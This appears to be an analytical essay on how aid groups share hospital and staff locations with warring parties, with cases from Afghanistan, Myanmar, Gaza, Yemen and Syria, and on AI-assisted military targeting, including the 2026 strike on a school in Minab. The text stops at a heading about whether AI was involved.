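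Some handheld devices stored records locally, which made them more useful to a captor than devices that kept records on a distant server. In 2022 The New York Times reported that German security researchers had bought one on eBay for $68 and found the records of 2,632 people, mostly from Afghanistan and Iraq. The Taliban may have used such equipment in 2016, when witnesses to a bus ambush in Kunduz province reportedly said that the attackers had checked passengers with a fingerprint scanner to find members of the security forces. The Taliban have killed and detained former soldiers since 2021, but they could also have identified them through neighbours or paper files. No public investigation appears to have traced a particular killing to a captured database.

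In February 2022 a British defence official emailed a spreadsheet outside the government, believing it had about 150 entries. It had about 33,000 lines, with the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many because they had worked with British forces. The government discovered the leak in August 2023, when someone posted extracts on Facebook.

Whether the leak led to harm is disputed. Paul Rimmer, a former senior official who reviewed the case for the government, concluded in 2025 that being on the spreadsheet was unlikely on its own to make someone a target, partly because the Taliban already had much other data. But in a survey submitted to Parliament by the charity Refugee Legal Support and university researchers, Afghans linked the leak to nearly 50 killings of relatives or colleagues. The respondents were in a good position to know who had died, but not whether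 the killers had seen the spreadsheet.

The ICRC announced the theft the day after confirming it and sent teams to remote communities to inform people in person. The British government instead obtained a court order that forbade the press to report the leak, or the order itself, until July 2025. It feared that publicity would prompt the Taliban to look for the spreadsheet, and it secretly began moving some of those most at risk to Britain. The secrecy may have protected people, but it also left most of those listed unable to take their own precautions for nearly two years.

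### Records passed on from Bangladesh to Myanmar

From 2018, the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the government of Bangladesh jointly registered Rohingya refugees, who had fled the army in neighbouring Myanmar. Registration gave them the identity cards they needed for aid. Bangladesh then sent their details to Myanmar's government so that it could verify who might return. The data covered more than 800,000 people, according to Malay Mail (2021).

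Human Rights Watch (2021) found that UNHCR had not carried out the full data impact assessment its own policies required, and in some cases had not obtained informed consent to share the data with Myanmar. UNHCR replied that staff had asked refugees separately and expressly about this. Both accounts could be partly right, because someone asked about data sharing at the interview that leads to a ration card may reasonably suspect, even if the question is separate, that they will lose food if they say no.

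UNHCR said the exercise also served to establish where the refugees had lived and their right to return, so the data had a protective purpose. Human Rights Watch reported that some refugees went into hiding in the camps after learning that Myanmar had cleared them for return. Mass returns did not follow, and it is unclear what else Myanmar did with the records.

The provider has little control when protective data reaches the wrong hands. UNHCR could set terms for Bangladesh, but it had no comparable influence over Myanmar. Aid groups in Syria had the same problem with Russia and its ally, the Syrian government.

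### How far the comparison with coordinates goes

Providers cannot take back either kind of data. In *The UN’s refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, Rahman recalls warning in 2017 that biometric data is virtually impossible to get rid of once someone has collected or shared it. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of holders. If each holder had a 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) of leaking its copy in any year, and their failures were independent, the chance of a leak over five years would be 23 per cent with one holder and 72 per cent with five.

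An enemy usually learns more from a list of people than from a list of hospitals. Most hospitals are easy to find anyway, but an enemy cannot tell by looking that a man in Kandahar used to be an interpreter. Personal data also stays useful for longer, because people cannot change their irises, while a clinic can move, at some expense.

The ICRC's missing-person files and hospital notifications also differ in who needs to see them. The ICRC can look for a missing child without showing its files to any army, so it loses little by keeping them as secret as possible. A notification protects a hospital only if an armed force reads it. Better encryption would help protect both kinds of data from hackers, but it wouldn't stop a hostile recipient from misusing them. The ICRC, Afghan and Rohingya cases are therefore good evidence of how sensitive data gets into the wrong hands, but much weaker evidence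 of what happens to a hospital once a hostile force has its coordinates.

### Israel's demand for staff lists

In March 2025 Israel published new registration rules for international aid groups working in Gaza and the West Bank. Each group had to submit the full name, contact details and passport or identity number of every employee, according to JNS's *Israel orders Doctors without Borders out of Gaza after broken pledge* (2026). A team under the Ministry of Diaspora Affairs and Combating Antisemitism took over registration from the social affairs ministry. The team includes the police and the General Security Service, Israel's domestic intelligence agency, according to the medical charity Médecins du Monde.

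COGAT, the Israeli defence ministry body for civilian affairs in the Palestinian territories, said registration would keep Hamas from infiltrating aid groups and using them as a disguise, according to Al Arabiya's *Israel says top court upholds aid groups Gaza ban* (2026). Israel had also said registration would stop armed groups from diverting aid, although aid agencies dispute that much was diverted. Israel's foreign ministry named two MSF employees as members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Israel identified them without a staff list, but a list would let it check other employees before they were publicly accused or killed.

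The aid groups feared for their employees. The Aid Worker Security Database recorded 194 aid workers killed in the Palestinian territories in 2024 and 122 in 2025, according to Future of Good (2026), and 15 of MSF's staff had died in Gaza since the war began. A list of names could endanger someone whom soldiers detain at a checkpoint or whom the military wants to find at home, though it would have made little difference to someone killed in a bombed building. MSF (2026) cited intimidation and arbitrary detention as well as attacks. The groups could not be sure how Israel would use the names, and they had already seen it strike sites whose coordinates they had shared.

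In a joint statement, 53 international NGOs also objected on legal grounds, writing that giving sensitive personal data to a party to the conflict would breach their duties of care and data protection. Many feared lawsuits from their own employees under European privacy law, according to *High Court upholds rules requiring Gaza, West Bank aid groups* (Hasson, 2026).

MSF tried to compromise. On 24 January 2026, MSF (2026) said it was prepared to share a defined list of staff as an exceptional measure. The list would include only staff who had consented, and Israel could use it only for administrative purposes and not in ways that endangered them, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Six days later, MSF withdrew the offer because it had not received the assurances it wanted. The administrative condition would have been difficult to meet because Israel wanted the names for security screening. Israel's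 diaspora affairs minister, Amichai Chikli, accused MSF of breaking a public pledge. COGAT pointed out that Hamas had called on groups to withhold their lists on the same day. Hamas has its own reasons to oppose vetting, so the timing does not show that MSF's fears were insincere.

#### Who complied

On 30 December 2025 Israel told 37 organisations, including MSF, Oxfam, CARE and the Norwegian Refugee Council, that their registrations were expiring. They had until 1 March to submit their staff lists or stop work. Oxfam refused outright, and Human Rights Watch (2026) described all 37 as barred for withholding staff data. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), Israel had approved 24 groups by then, and by March it had approved 30 and refused 19. Another 47 were still under review. Since the rules require a list, the approved groups presumably supplied one.

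Israel said that the first 24 groups brought in 99 per cent of Gaza's aid. But OCHA estimated that if the barred groups stopped work, one in three health facilities would close immediately and 20,000 patients a month would lose specialised care. Both could be true if the Israeli figure measures the volume of supplies, because a surgical team adds almost nothing to that volume.

#### The court cases

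More than 15 groups went to court in February and won a temporary injunction on the 27th, a day after MSF's last international staff had to leave. The injunction lasted until 19 May, when Israel's High Court of Justice rejected the petition and gave the groups 30 days to hand over their lists or stop work. The court called the requirement "a limited and proportionate measure" and recorded the state's assurance that it would store and process the information under Israeli privacy law. That assurance restrains careless handling, but the groups mainly feared what the security services might deliberately do with the names. On European privacy law, the court answered that Israel's powers come from Israeli law and that even the European rules allow some transfers for security reasons.

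The team can still reject a group that supplies a list if the group or its staff published a call to boycott Israel in the past seven years, or if the team judges that the group works to "delegitimise" the country. A group could therefore hand over every name, lose its registration and have no way of getting the names back.

These other grounds came before the court on 20 July. The state relied partly on public statements in refusing Save the Children, and on classified security concerns in refusing the Italian group CESVI. The judges urged the petitioners to withdraw their petitions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court urges international aid groups to withdraw registration petitions*.

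Some deregistered groups still work in Gaza through local staff. They cannot bring in foreign employees or supplies, so they buy what they can inside Gaza at much higher prices. They say that losing their international staff has exposed them to threats from local militias. In May, MSF was relying on medicine it had saved.

By November, a group of UN member states was pressing Israel's incoming government to allow unrestricted aid into Gaza (Massoud, 2026, *UN countries urge Israel's incoming government to open Gaza to unrestricted aid*). Later that month, al-Rozzi (2026) still questioned in *Israel Continues to Dismantle the Humanitarian System That Keeps Gaza Alive* whether the aid system could keep functioning under Israeli restrictions. The list requirement appears to remain in force, though a new government could change it.

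No public evidence shows that Israel has used a submitted list to harm anyone. The documented harm comes from the penalties for refusing, and it falls largely on patients who had no say in the decision.

### Public maps and satellite images

Patients and ambulance crews need to know where hospitals are, so governments and volunteers publish maps of them. Anyone can edit OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world, and download its hospital locations for a whole country. A leaked notification may therefore add little to what an attacker already knows. The locations of Gaza's hospitals were publicly known before the war, and Human Rights Watch reported that all 36 had been damaged or destroyed. Publicity did not protect them, but the maps are hard to blame because Israel would have known where the hospitals were without the maps.

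A public map is more dangerous for a clinic hidden in a basement or a cave. A volunteer who adds the clinic so that patients can find it may also help an air force find it. Deleting the entry does not remove downloaded copies, and because OpenStreetMap keeps a history of edits, the deletion may draw attention to the place.

Satellite monitoring can reveal locations that nobody on the ground chose to share. It is also one of the few ways to document destruction where investigators cannot go. The UN's satellite centre used it to estimate that about 81 per cent of Gaza's structures had been damaged by mid-October 2025.

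The Satellite Sentinel Project, which the actor George Clooney co-founded in 2010, used satellite images to deter attacks on civilians in Sudan. Analysts at Harvard studied commercial images of troop movements, burned villages and suspected mass graves, and the project published their findings online. In late January 2012 it warned that the Sudanese army was tightening its hold around the Kauda Valley, a rebel-held area of South Kordofan, and described roadwork there. Days later, rebels captured 29 Chinese road workers in the same state. People who had worked on the project later worried that its reports had helped the rebels find the workers.

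The timing suggests a link, but the rebels were fighting on their home ground and could easily have found a road crew with heavy machinery without the report. Proving the link would require evidence that they had read the report before planning the raid. Even so, the project had published military information that anyone could read, including the rebels. Its analysts had been thinking mainly about the danger the army posed to civilians, but the people captured in the raid were civilians working on the government's side of the front.

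## What sharing locations does to neutrality

Even if a notification list never leaks, the aid group that sent it has given information about a war zone to one of the sides fighting there. Aid workers depend on every side believing they take no part in the war. If fighters at a checkpoint think a convoy is working with the enemy's air force, the convoy is in danger even if the air force never attacks it.

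Notification could damage three of the principles that aid groups work by. Neutrality, as OCHA defines it, means not taking sides in hostilities or in political, racial, religious or ideological controversies. Impartiality means giving aid according to need alone, starting with the most urgent cases. Independence means keeping aid separate from the political, economic and military aims of others in the area. *A Principled Response*, a study of aid in Yemen by the Sana'a Center, a think tank specialising in the country, gives these definitions and argues that the aid operation there undermined its own neutrality, partly by sending the Saudi-led coalition so much detailed information.

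### How notification could be neutral

A red cross on a hospital roof favours no side, because every side can see it and it shows only that the building is a hospital. Notification is neutral in the same way if the aid group tells all sides, describes only its own sites and reveals nothing militarily useful. Notification systems in Yemen and elsewhere have often fallen short on all three conditions.

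OCHA has mostly notified governments, because they have the aircraft. In Yemen it told the coalition and not the Houthis, the armed movement that holds the capital, Sana'a. In Syria it told the US-led coalition, Turkey and Russia, but not the armed opposition. A force without aircraft loses little by being left out, but its fighters may not see it that way. Papers showing that a group had notified the coalition could get its convoy through some checkpoints, but practitioners told Bebbington and colleagues that in parts of Yemen the same papers could endanger it by making armed men think the group was linked to the enemy. Some groups stopped travelling to those areas, and others stopped notifying the coalition.

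Sharing the locations with every side would answer that complaint, but it could endanger patients. The UN Board of Inquiry into the Idlib strikes recommended notifying all parties directly, including the Syrian government. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre objected that the government had already told the UN that it no longer regarded any health facility in Idlib as civilian, so giving it the facilities' locations would help it bomb them.

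That objection is strong, and neutrality doesn't seem to require what the Board proposed. An aid group can apply one rule to everyone, such as sharing locations with any force that flies over its hospitals and can be trusted to spare them. This rule takes no side, even if only one side meets the condition. But someone has to judge who can be trusted. A government that fails the test will call the judgment political, and it may control the group's visas.

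Yemen's list of notified sites went well beyond aid groups' own warehouses. In 2015 the UN's resident coordinator decided to notify humanitarian sites and every location where the UN Development Programme had liaison officers. The Sana'a Center's *To Stay and Deliver* reports that this put most of the Houthi-controlled government buildings in Sana'a on the list. Many were still listed in 2021, including the foreign ministry. A foreign ministry is normally a civilian object, so the coalition should have spared it anyway. But by listing these buildings, the UN was asking one side to spare the other side's government offices, which gave the coalition its own reason to doubt the UN's neutrality.

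An army learns very little from the location of a well-known clinic, but the coalition asked aid groups for much more than locations. For a journey by road, they had to supply the route, cargo details, photographs, and the names and phone numbers of all the staff travelling. The Sana'a Center says that this is far more information than a force needs to avoid hitting a convoy, and that it is unclear how the coalition used it.

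Some of these demands are easy to justify. A photograph can help a drone operator recognise a truck, and a working phone number for someone in the World Central Kitchen convoy might have saved seven lives. But once a force can reach the convoy's leader, the other passengers' numbers add almost nothing to their safety and, like the staff lists that Israel later demanded, are more useful for checking up on people. Bebbington and colleagues also heard that some soldiers valued notification systems for building a "common operating picture", a shared view of everything in the area, which is a military use even if it never leads to an attack on a clinic.

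Humanitarian guidance allows aid groups to compromise on neutrality as a last resort. According to the Sana'a Center, the need must be critical, there must be no alternative, and the compromise must be temporary, with a plan for ending it. Its example of a justified compromise is the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2016–17, when medical teams worked alongside Iraqi army medics because no humanitarian organisation could operate close enough to the front. The teams treated about 20,000 people in nine months, and humanitarian organisations took over as the fighting moved on. In Yemen the need was critical, but aid groups could have protected a convoy without handing over every passenger's phone number, and by 2021 the arrangement had lasted six years.

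### When fighters take over a notified site

Suppose an aid group has given an air force a list of 200 clinics and warehouses to avoid bombing, and fighters fill one of the warehouses with rockets. The group must either leave the warehouse on the list, which helps protect the rockets, or take it off, which alerts the air force to the site.

If the entry stays on the list, the air force may still attack the warehouse, but planners who find rockets in one listed building will trust the other 199 entries less. Russia's ambassador used one such claim to cast doubt on the whole Syrian list.

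To stop recipients from reading too much into removals, OCHA's 2021 note on the Syrian system states that removing an entry reflects no judgment about whether the law protects the site. That is a useful legal safeguard, but an intelligence officer may still wonder why an entry was removed.

The remedy that Chatham House describes, updating the list at regular intervals without giving reasons, hides a seizure better than a same-day removal does. How much better depends on whether the group also removes sites that closed for other reasons. Suppose that over a year the group closes 24 sites for ordinary reasons, such as lost funding, and fighters seize three more. If the group removes all 27 without explanation, any one removal has a one-in-nine chance of being a seized site. But if it removes seized sites promptly and forgets the closed ones, almost every removal points to fighters. NRC's observation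 that aid groups are slow to remove sites is therefore important.

Even a well-run update reveals something about which sites have been seized. Each listed site had a 1.5 per cent chance of being seized that year (three in 200), but each removed site has an 11 per cent chance of having been seized (three in 27). An air force with drones could look at all 27 without much trouble, and would probably start with the warehouses near the front.

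Updating less often doesn't improve those odds, because closures and seizures accumulate together, but it does make the information older. With updates every three months, fighters have held a seized warehouse for about six weeks on average when its entry disappears, and the rockets may no longer be there. The warehouse stays on the list during those six weeks, so each group has to choose between shielding the fighters for longer and informing on them sooner.

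A narrow list makes the choice easier. Removing a building from a list of places where aid groups work shows only that the group has left, which happens for many reasons, whereas removing it from a list of civilian buildings suggests that it is no longer civilian. Gaza's system listed only sites that a humanitarian partner ran, and removed temporary ones, such as food distribution points, as soon as the work there finished. Updating such a list periodically protects the aid group fairly well against accusations of spying, but only partly hides the seizure of the warehouse.

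### When notice becomes permission

Once a state has agreed to a relief operation, the law does not require aid groups to get approval for each journey. But the warring parties can still inspect cargo and prescribe routes and times, which makes it easy for them to treat notice of a journey as a request for permission.

In Yemen the UN helped turn notification into a request for permission. Its security rules required the coalition to acknowledge each movement before UN staff could set out, so both the UN and the coalition came to treat a movement without an acknowledgement as unauthorised. In 2019 Emirati forces at the Dubab checkpoint, on the road between Aden and the port of Al-Mokha, turned back convoys that could not prove the coalition had cleared them. The Sana'a Center puts the notice period at 72 hours and points out that help therefore could not arrive for at least three days after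 a sudden displacement. The UN's humanitarian flights also had to submit their passenger lists 72 hours ahead, and could change them afterwards only for a medical evacuation. Delays like these can undermine impartiality, because aid goes first to the places the coalition has cleared, which may not be those in greatest need.

The coalition required the same procedure in areas of the south that its allies governed and where air strikes were rare. Notification could do little there to prevent accidental bombings, so it mainly gave the coalition control over humanitarian work.

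Chatham House blames both belligerents and the UN. Some belligerents seized the chance to control aid work, but UN officials had also made acknowledgement a requirement in their own security rules, and none wanted to be the one who relaxed a rule shortly before an attack. Independent aid groups had more freedom but didn't always benefit from it. In Syria, some of their security managers would not approve a journey until the Russian military had acknowledged it. In Nigeria's Yobe State, cargo notifications are requests that a state government agency vets and signs.

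Aid groups still have good reasons to want an acknowledgement. It shows that someone received the message and makes it harder to claim ignorance later, which is why the Board of Inquiry on Syria wanted recipients to confirm receipt. Waiting for one can also be sensible when aircraft are attacking vehicles on the road ahead, and a group that is free to leave but chooses to wait is managing its own risk. But if the group may not set out without a reply, the recipient can stop a convoy by leaving an email unanswered, without giving a reason.

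### When a missing entry becomes an excuse

At about 2.40 a.m. on 21 January 2022, coalition aircraft bombed a Houthi-run detention centre in Saada, in northern Yemen. Medical workers reported 82 dead, including 16 who had gunshot wounds because Houthi guards had fired on detainees trying to escape. Euronews (2022) reported that by 26 January the coalition was saying the site was not on a no-target list agreed with UN agencies. Two days later it added that neither the UN nor international aid organisations had submitted the coordinates. Its spokesman called the place a "Special Security Camp" and said the nearest prison was 1.8 kilometres away.

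The evidence that it was a prison is strong. The ICRC (2022) said on the day of the attack that the strikes had hit facilities used for detention. Aid workers quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Latest Round of Saudi-UAE-Led Attacks Targets Civilians* (2022) said the Houthis had turned a former barracks into a detention centre in 2020. The UN human rights office had recently visited the site and seen no sign that it still had a military function.

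Since the site had been a barracks, coalition planners may have believed that it still was. That would be a defence based on mistaken intelligence, and it would depend on whether they had done everything feasible to check a building whose use had changed two years earlier. The site's absence from the list does not help answer that question. The prison belonged to the Houthis, and no aid group had a duty to report it. The coalition also had a say in what the list contained, since permanent sites were added only once it had accepted them, according to Global Observatory's *Improving “Notification” Critical to Safe Humanitarian Work* (2019).

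Listing a site also did not reliably prevent attacks on it. In 2016 a coalition air strike destroyed MSF's hospital in Abs, in north-west Yemen, and killed 19 people, although MSF had given the hospital's coordinates to the Saudi military.

Syria's government had made a similar excuse in February 2016, after four strikes on an MSF-supported hospital in Maaret al-Numan, in Idlib, killed at least 25 people. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, the government partly blamed MSF for not telling it where the hospital was. The government also said that the United States had carried out the attack, in which case telling Syria the location would have made no difference.

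#### Yemen's list

The longer a list grows, the more natural it sounds to offer a site's absence from it as an excuse. Nobody would infer anything from a prison's absence from a list of 50 aid warehouses, but a planner might well assume that a list including cement factories, ministries and supermarkets covers everything civilian.

Yemen's list began in 2015 with humanitarian premises, on the model of Gaza's. By late 2018 the UN counted up to 30,000 fixed sites and the Saudis more than 64,000. The Saudi figure may include expired temporary entries, but with totals that far apart, the two sides could hardly have been sure they were working from the same list. The coalition's liaison staff said they regularly felt overwhelmed by the number of requests, which slowed their replies.

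Software can compare a proposed target with 30,000 points almost instantly, so the length of the list alone doesn't necessarily make it unusable for a well-equipped air force. Reliability is a more serious problem. OCHA can be fairly confident about a warehouse that a UN agency runs, but it can't know what goes on inside a cement factory, and each entry that turns out to be wrong gives planners another reason to discount the hospitals on the list.

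A longer list might save a school or water station, but armed forces have to identify such places anyway. Some practitioners in Bebbington and colleagues' study suspected that militaries had come to rely on notification instead of gathering this information themselves. If so, every new category on the UN's list shifts a little more of the attacker's work onto aid groups. To that extent, Chatham House's advice to list only premises that humanitarian organisations control seems right, although it would leave some schools and water stations dependent on the attacker's own research.

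### Choosing whom to tell

MSF and the ICRC deal with belligerents directly, so any security guarantee comes from the people who would have to honour it. This also keeps them outside the UN's security rules. The Sana'a Center left both out of its criticism of the Yemen operation because their independent arrangements had given them more flexibility and a stronger presence. But this approach takes experienced staff who know people on every side, and a small Yemeni charity is unlikely to have a contact at the coalition's headquarters in Riyadh. It can also fail when it is needed most, since Chatham House reports that organisations could no longer reach their contacts in armed groups during some intense fighting.

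MSF normally shares hospital locations with everyone, but in Syria it didn't. The government had never given it permission to work in the country, so it was helping hospitals only in opposition-held areas. After the Maaret al-Numan strikes, AP's *Syrian gov't not given GPS data of hospital hit by strike* reported that MSF and the medical staff had decided together which locations to share. MSF gave Russia's ambassadors in Paris and Geneva the coordinates of three hospitals in areas of very intense fighting and withheld the others. Isabelle Defourny, MSF's operations director, said the staff did not know which choice would protect them better. She said that MSF "maybe" regretted not sharing the location of the hospital that had just been hit, but that Kunduz had shown that sharing coordinates did not protect a hospital either. She expected more staff to ask MSF to share their locations now.

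Deciding hospital by hospital whether to share locations makes sense because the risks are different for a well-known hospital that aircraft have already bombed, like the one in Maaret al-Numan, than for a clinic in an unmarked basement. Neutrality doesn't require the same decision for both. MSF's willingness to talk to Russia also matters, because a group that shared locations only with the opposition's allies would have been much easier to accuse of taking sides.

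In Somalia, the United States both sponsored the system and was a party to the war. In an April 2017 letter, USAID invited aid groups there to send it the locations of their offices, hospitals and camps, and said it would pass them to American military planners. A month earlier, President Trump had declared parts of the country an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the limits on air strikes against the Islamist group al-Shabab. The Intercept's *U.S. Signals Possible Airstrikes in Somalia* (2017) quotes aid officials who read the letter as a clear sign that more bombing was coming. One called it "the responsible way to go about an irresponsible expansion" of the war. Jeremy Konyndyk, who had run the USAID office behind the letter under President Obama, said such requests were usual when the United States stepped up a bombing campaign, and were meant to keep aid workers from being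 hit by accident.

Both could be right, because the request was a sensible precaution but complying with it still meant reporting to one side's government. Practitioners told Bebbington and colleagues that armed groups could accuse participants of collaborating with the US military. Oladipo (2026) reports in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* that strikes have increased sharply, so that accusation may be easier to make now.

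Humanitarians in Yemen reminded the Houthis of their legal obligations instead of notifying them of aid locations. This was less unequal than it looks, because the Houthis already knew much of what a notification would have contained. Aid missions in their territory needed their authorisation, and their men controlled the roads. They lacked this knowledge in government-held areas, which mattered more as their weapons improved. In January 2022 they attacked Abu Dhabi's airport with missiles and drones, and a force that can do that needs the coordinates of aid sites as much as many air forces do.

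From 2017, Ukraine's first system covered only humanitarian movements, not hospitals, and passed the details to a civil-military team serving the Ukrainian forces in the east. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, any Ukrainian hospital considering sending its location to Moscow would have had Idlib as a precedent.

### The case for refusing

Aid groups that refuse to share locations can point to the record of the governments that would receive the data. MSF's *Medical Care in the Crosshairs* (2026) reports that as many as 80 per cent of the incidents against medical care in 2024 were attributed to states, and OCHA's systems mostly notify states. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre described information sharing in Syria as "the cause of the problem; not its solution". Refusing also keeps the other side from seeing a group as an informant, and means the group doesn't have to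 ask permission for every trip.

The 80 per cent figure can also support the opposite conclusion. If states do most of the damage, their behaviour matters most, and some of that damage may be accidental. Refusing to share locations does little to hide a large hospital, and it gives the attacker an excuse afterwards, as Syria's government showed at Maaret al-Numan. It also leaves prosecutors without a dated message to show what the attacker knew.

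The organisations that joined the Syrian system in 2018 were relying on UN reporting of attacks to make the risk of sharing hospital locations worthwhile. According to The Century Foundation, the Syrian American Medical Society said OCHA had promised to monitor and report alleged attacks. But the Board of Inquiry later found that the UN had not systematically verified or recorded the attacks reported to it.

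Refusing to share a location is therefore easiest to defend for a hidden clinic that faces a hostile air force, and hardest for a large public hospital whose location everyone knows. In either case, the staff are best placed to decide, provided they are free to say no.

Aid groups often share their locations under pressure. Some donors in Syria would not support hospitals outside the UN notification system. In Somalia, groups funded by USAID felt pressure to join because they didn't want their funder to think they were careless about security. Lawyers add to the pressure. Bebbington and colleagues heard of programmes that stopped until staff could show that they had reduced the risks, and a notification is an easy way to show this. Some practitioners also felt that they had to notify a site if they wanted official recognition that an attack on it was a violation. An aid group that joins for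 any of these reasons lets a donor or a lawyer, who won't be in the building if it is attacked, decide whether the air force can be trusted.

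## Protected sites in AI-assisted targeting

When an armed force accepts a notification of a hospital's location, it adds the hospital to the databases its staff check before an attack. Staff increasingly use AI-assisted targeting software, which combines data and ranks or proposes targets for people to approve. The software can help spare the hospital only if the record is accurate and connected to the list of targets. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. An American analyst had flagged changes at the site seven years earlier, in a tool that was not linked to the target database.

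### From database to strike

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 to search drone footage for militant hideouts. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a much broader tool that now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other feeds on one screen. When an officer clicks on a target, the software proposes a unit, a weapon and an angle of attack. Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine systems, according to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

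Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, was added to Maven in late 2024. Commanders can use the combined system to list targets of a given type, such as missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After a strike, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents for the people using Maven.

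Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, said AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets. Fixed sites such as naval bases usually come from a list the United States has compiled over decades and CENTCOM maintains. Officers plan strikes on these sites in advance, and Maven can then help them decide the order of the strikes and which weapons to use.

A person or program checks a proposed target against a no-strike list, and a match should halt the strike until a special review. If there is no match, the building may be a legitimate target, or it may be a protected site that nobody recorded. The check doesn't show which, so people still have to find out what the building is now.

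American doctrine includes several such checks. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, officers developing a target must confirm that it is lawful, using current intelligence from all sources instead of accepting a label inherited from a database. Military lawyers review targets at each level of command. Target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, is optional. Albergotti adds that reviewers recheck targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare new satellite images with old ones.

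### The strike on the Minab school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school shared a block with naval buildings of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces and a lawful target. The school building had once belonged to the base. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off, took down the watchtowers and opened three public entrances. They painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The school had an online presence for years.

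The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the American target database, still classified the building as part of the base. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation into how this happened. In 2019 an analyst flagged the changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not connected to the target database, so the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. When asked about these flaws, the DIA did not address them directly but said its analysts' work was thorough.

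The New York Times reported that the images used were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, at least three years after the building had been fenced off and repainted. Their age therefore doesn't fully explain the mistake, since the analyst had noticed the changes that same year. It seems more likely that nobody re-examined the building, because the database already classified it.

American and Israeli strikes across Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). The Minab school announced that it was closing and teachers started calling parents, but many families said they had half an hour or less before the first missile hit. Accounts of the time of impact differ by up to an hour and a half. Just Security puts it between 10 and 10.45, while a teacher who survived remembered standing in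 the yard with her preschoolers at about 11.16.

Airwars (2026) counts at least two missiles, and Iran's education ministry says there were three. After the first struck, the principal moved a group of pupils into the prayer room, which the second then hit. Munitions experts identified fragments consistent with an American Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks.

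Iranian state media put the death toll at 40 within hours of the strike and later at 168, and several legal analyses published in March gave figures between 165 and 175. In April the Minab county prosecutor lowered the official total to 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars counts at least 157 people killed, all identified by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. At least 95 others were wounded. The true death toll is probably about 157, because the two counts differ by only one and Iran had little reason to lower its own figure without evidence. Boys used the ground floor of the school, which many reports call a girls' school, and the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the pupils killed.

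#### Whether an aid group had notified the school

Neither Just Security's legal analysis nor The Decoder's summary suggests that an aid organisation had given the United States the school's location. There was also very little time to do so once the war began, because the missiles hit Minab within two hours of the first strikes. Yemen's notification system, by comparison, started a month after the Saudi-led intervention began. Unless someone had sent the school's details before the war, the only relevant warning was the one the American military already had.

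Minab is therefore weak evidence about humanitarian notification, but it is strong evidence that a record of civilian use can fail to reach the people choosing targets even when the armed force already has it. Aid groups worry that recipients will distrust or abuse their data, but this information came from the military's own analyst, so the DIA didn't need persuading that the sender was neutral. The failure resembles the one at Kunduz, where the right location was in a database that the aircraft's crew couldn't readily use.

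### What the investigation found

By mid-March a preliminary American inquiry had concluded that US forces were probably responsible and that outdated data had led them to the school. President Trump had first blamed Iran. On 10 March a White House spokesperson said the Pentagon would publish a full report. According to Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026), the report had not appeared by late June, when Trump was saying the strike was not "on purpose". According to Airwars, the military's public position that month was that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the IRGC base.

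To force the report's release, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would limit travel funds for the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, until he released it. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported a further demand on 13 July. Investigators in an independent inquiry that began in March had interviewed service members involved in the strike, but CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

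According to Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), CNN also reported that month that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings of outdated intelligence on targets in Iran. Press TV is the Iranian state broadcaster and has a strong incentive to present the strike in the worst light, though here it was relaying CNN's reporting.

In September, Bloomberg quoted officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review who named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI as contributing causes, according to Erfan's newsletter *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). The headline overstates these findings, since AI is one cause among several. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) reports that officials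 had known within hours that the US military was responsible. If so, the months of silence had little to do with doubt about who fired the missiles.

The table sets the checks in the American process beside what has come out about Minab.

| Step | What should stop a strike on a school | Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the target record | Analysts reclassify a building when its use changes | An analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the entry stayed the same |
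| Ranking and planning | A no-strike entry, or a warning that the record is old | The entry was still military, and commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data |
| Vetting (optional) | A fresh test of the intelligence | Unclear whether anyone asked for it |
| Legal review | A lawyer rejects a civilian building | The old classification would have hidden the problem |
| Last look, 24 to 48 hours before | Reviewers compare new images with old | Unclear whether anyone compared them |
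| Between missiles | Someone observes what the first one hit | Unclear whether anyone reassessed |

The check in the last row may not have been realistic. The teacher in the yard said the second missile came less than a minute after the first, in which case it was already in flight when the first hit. But the principal had time to move pupils and call parents, which suggests a longer gap. Only the launch records could show whether anyone had the chance to call off the later missiles.

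### Whether AI was involved

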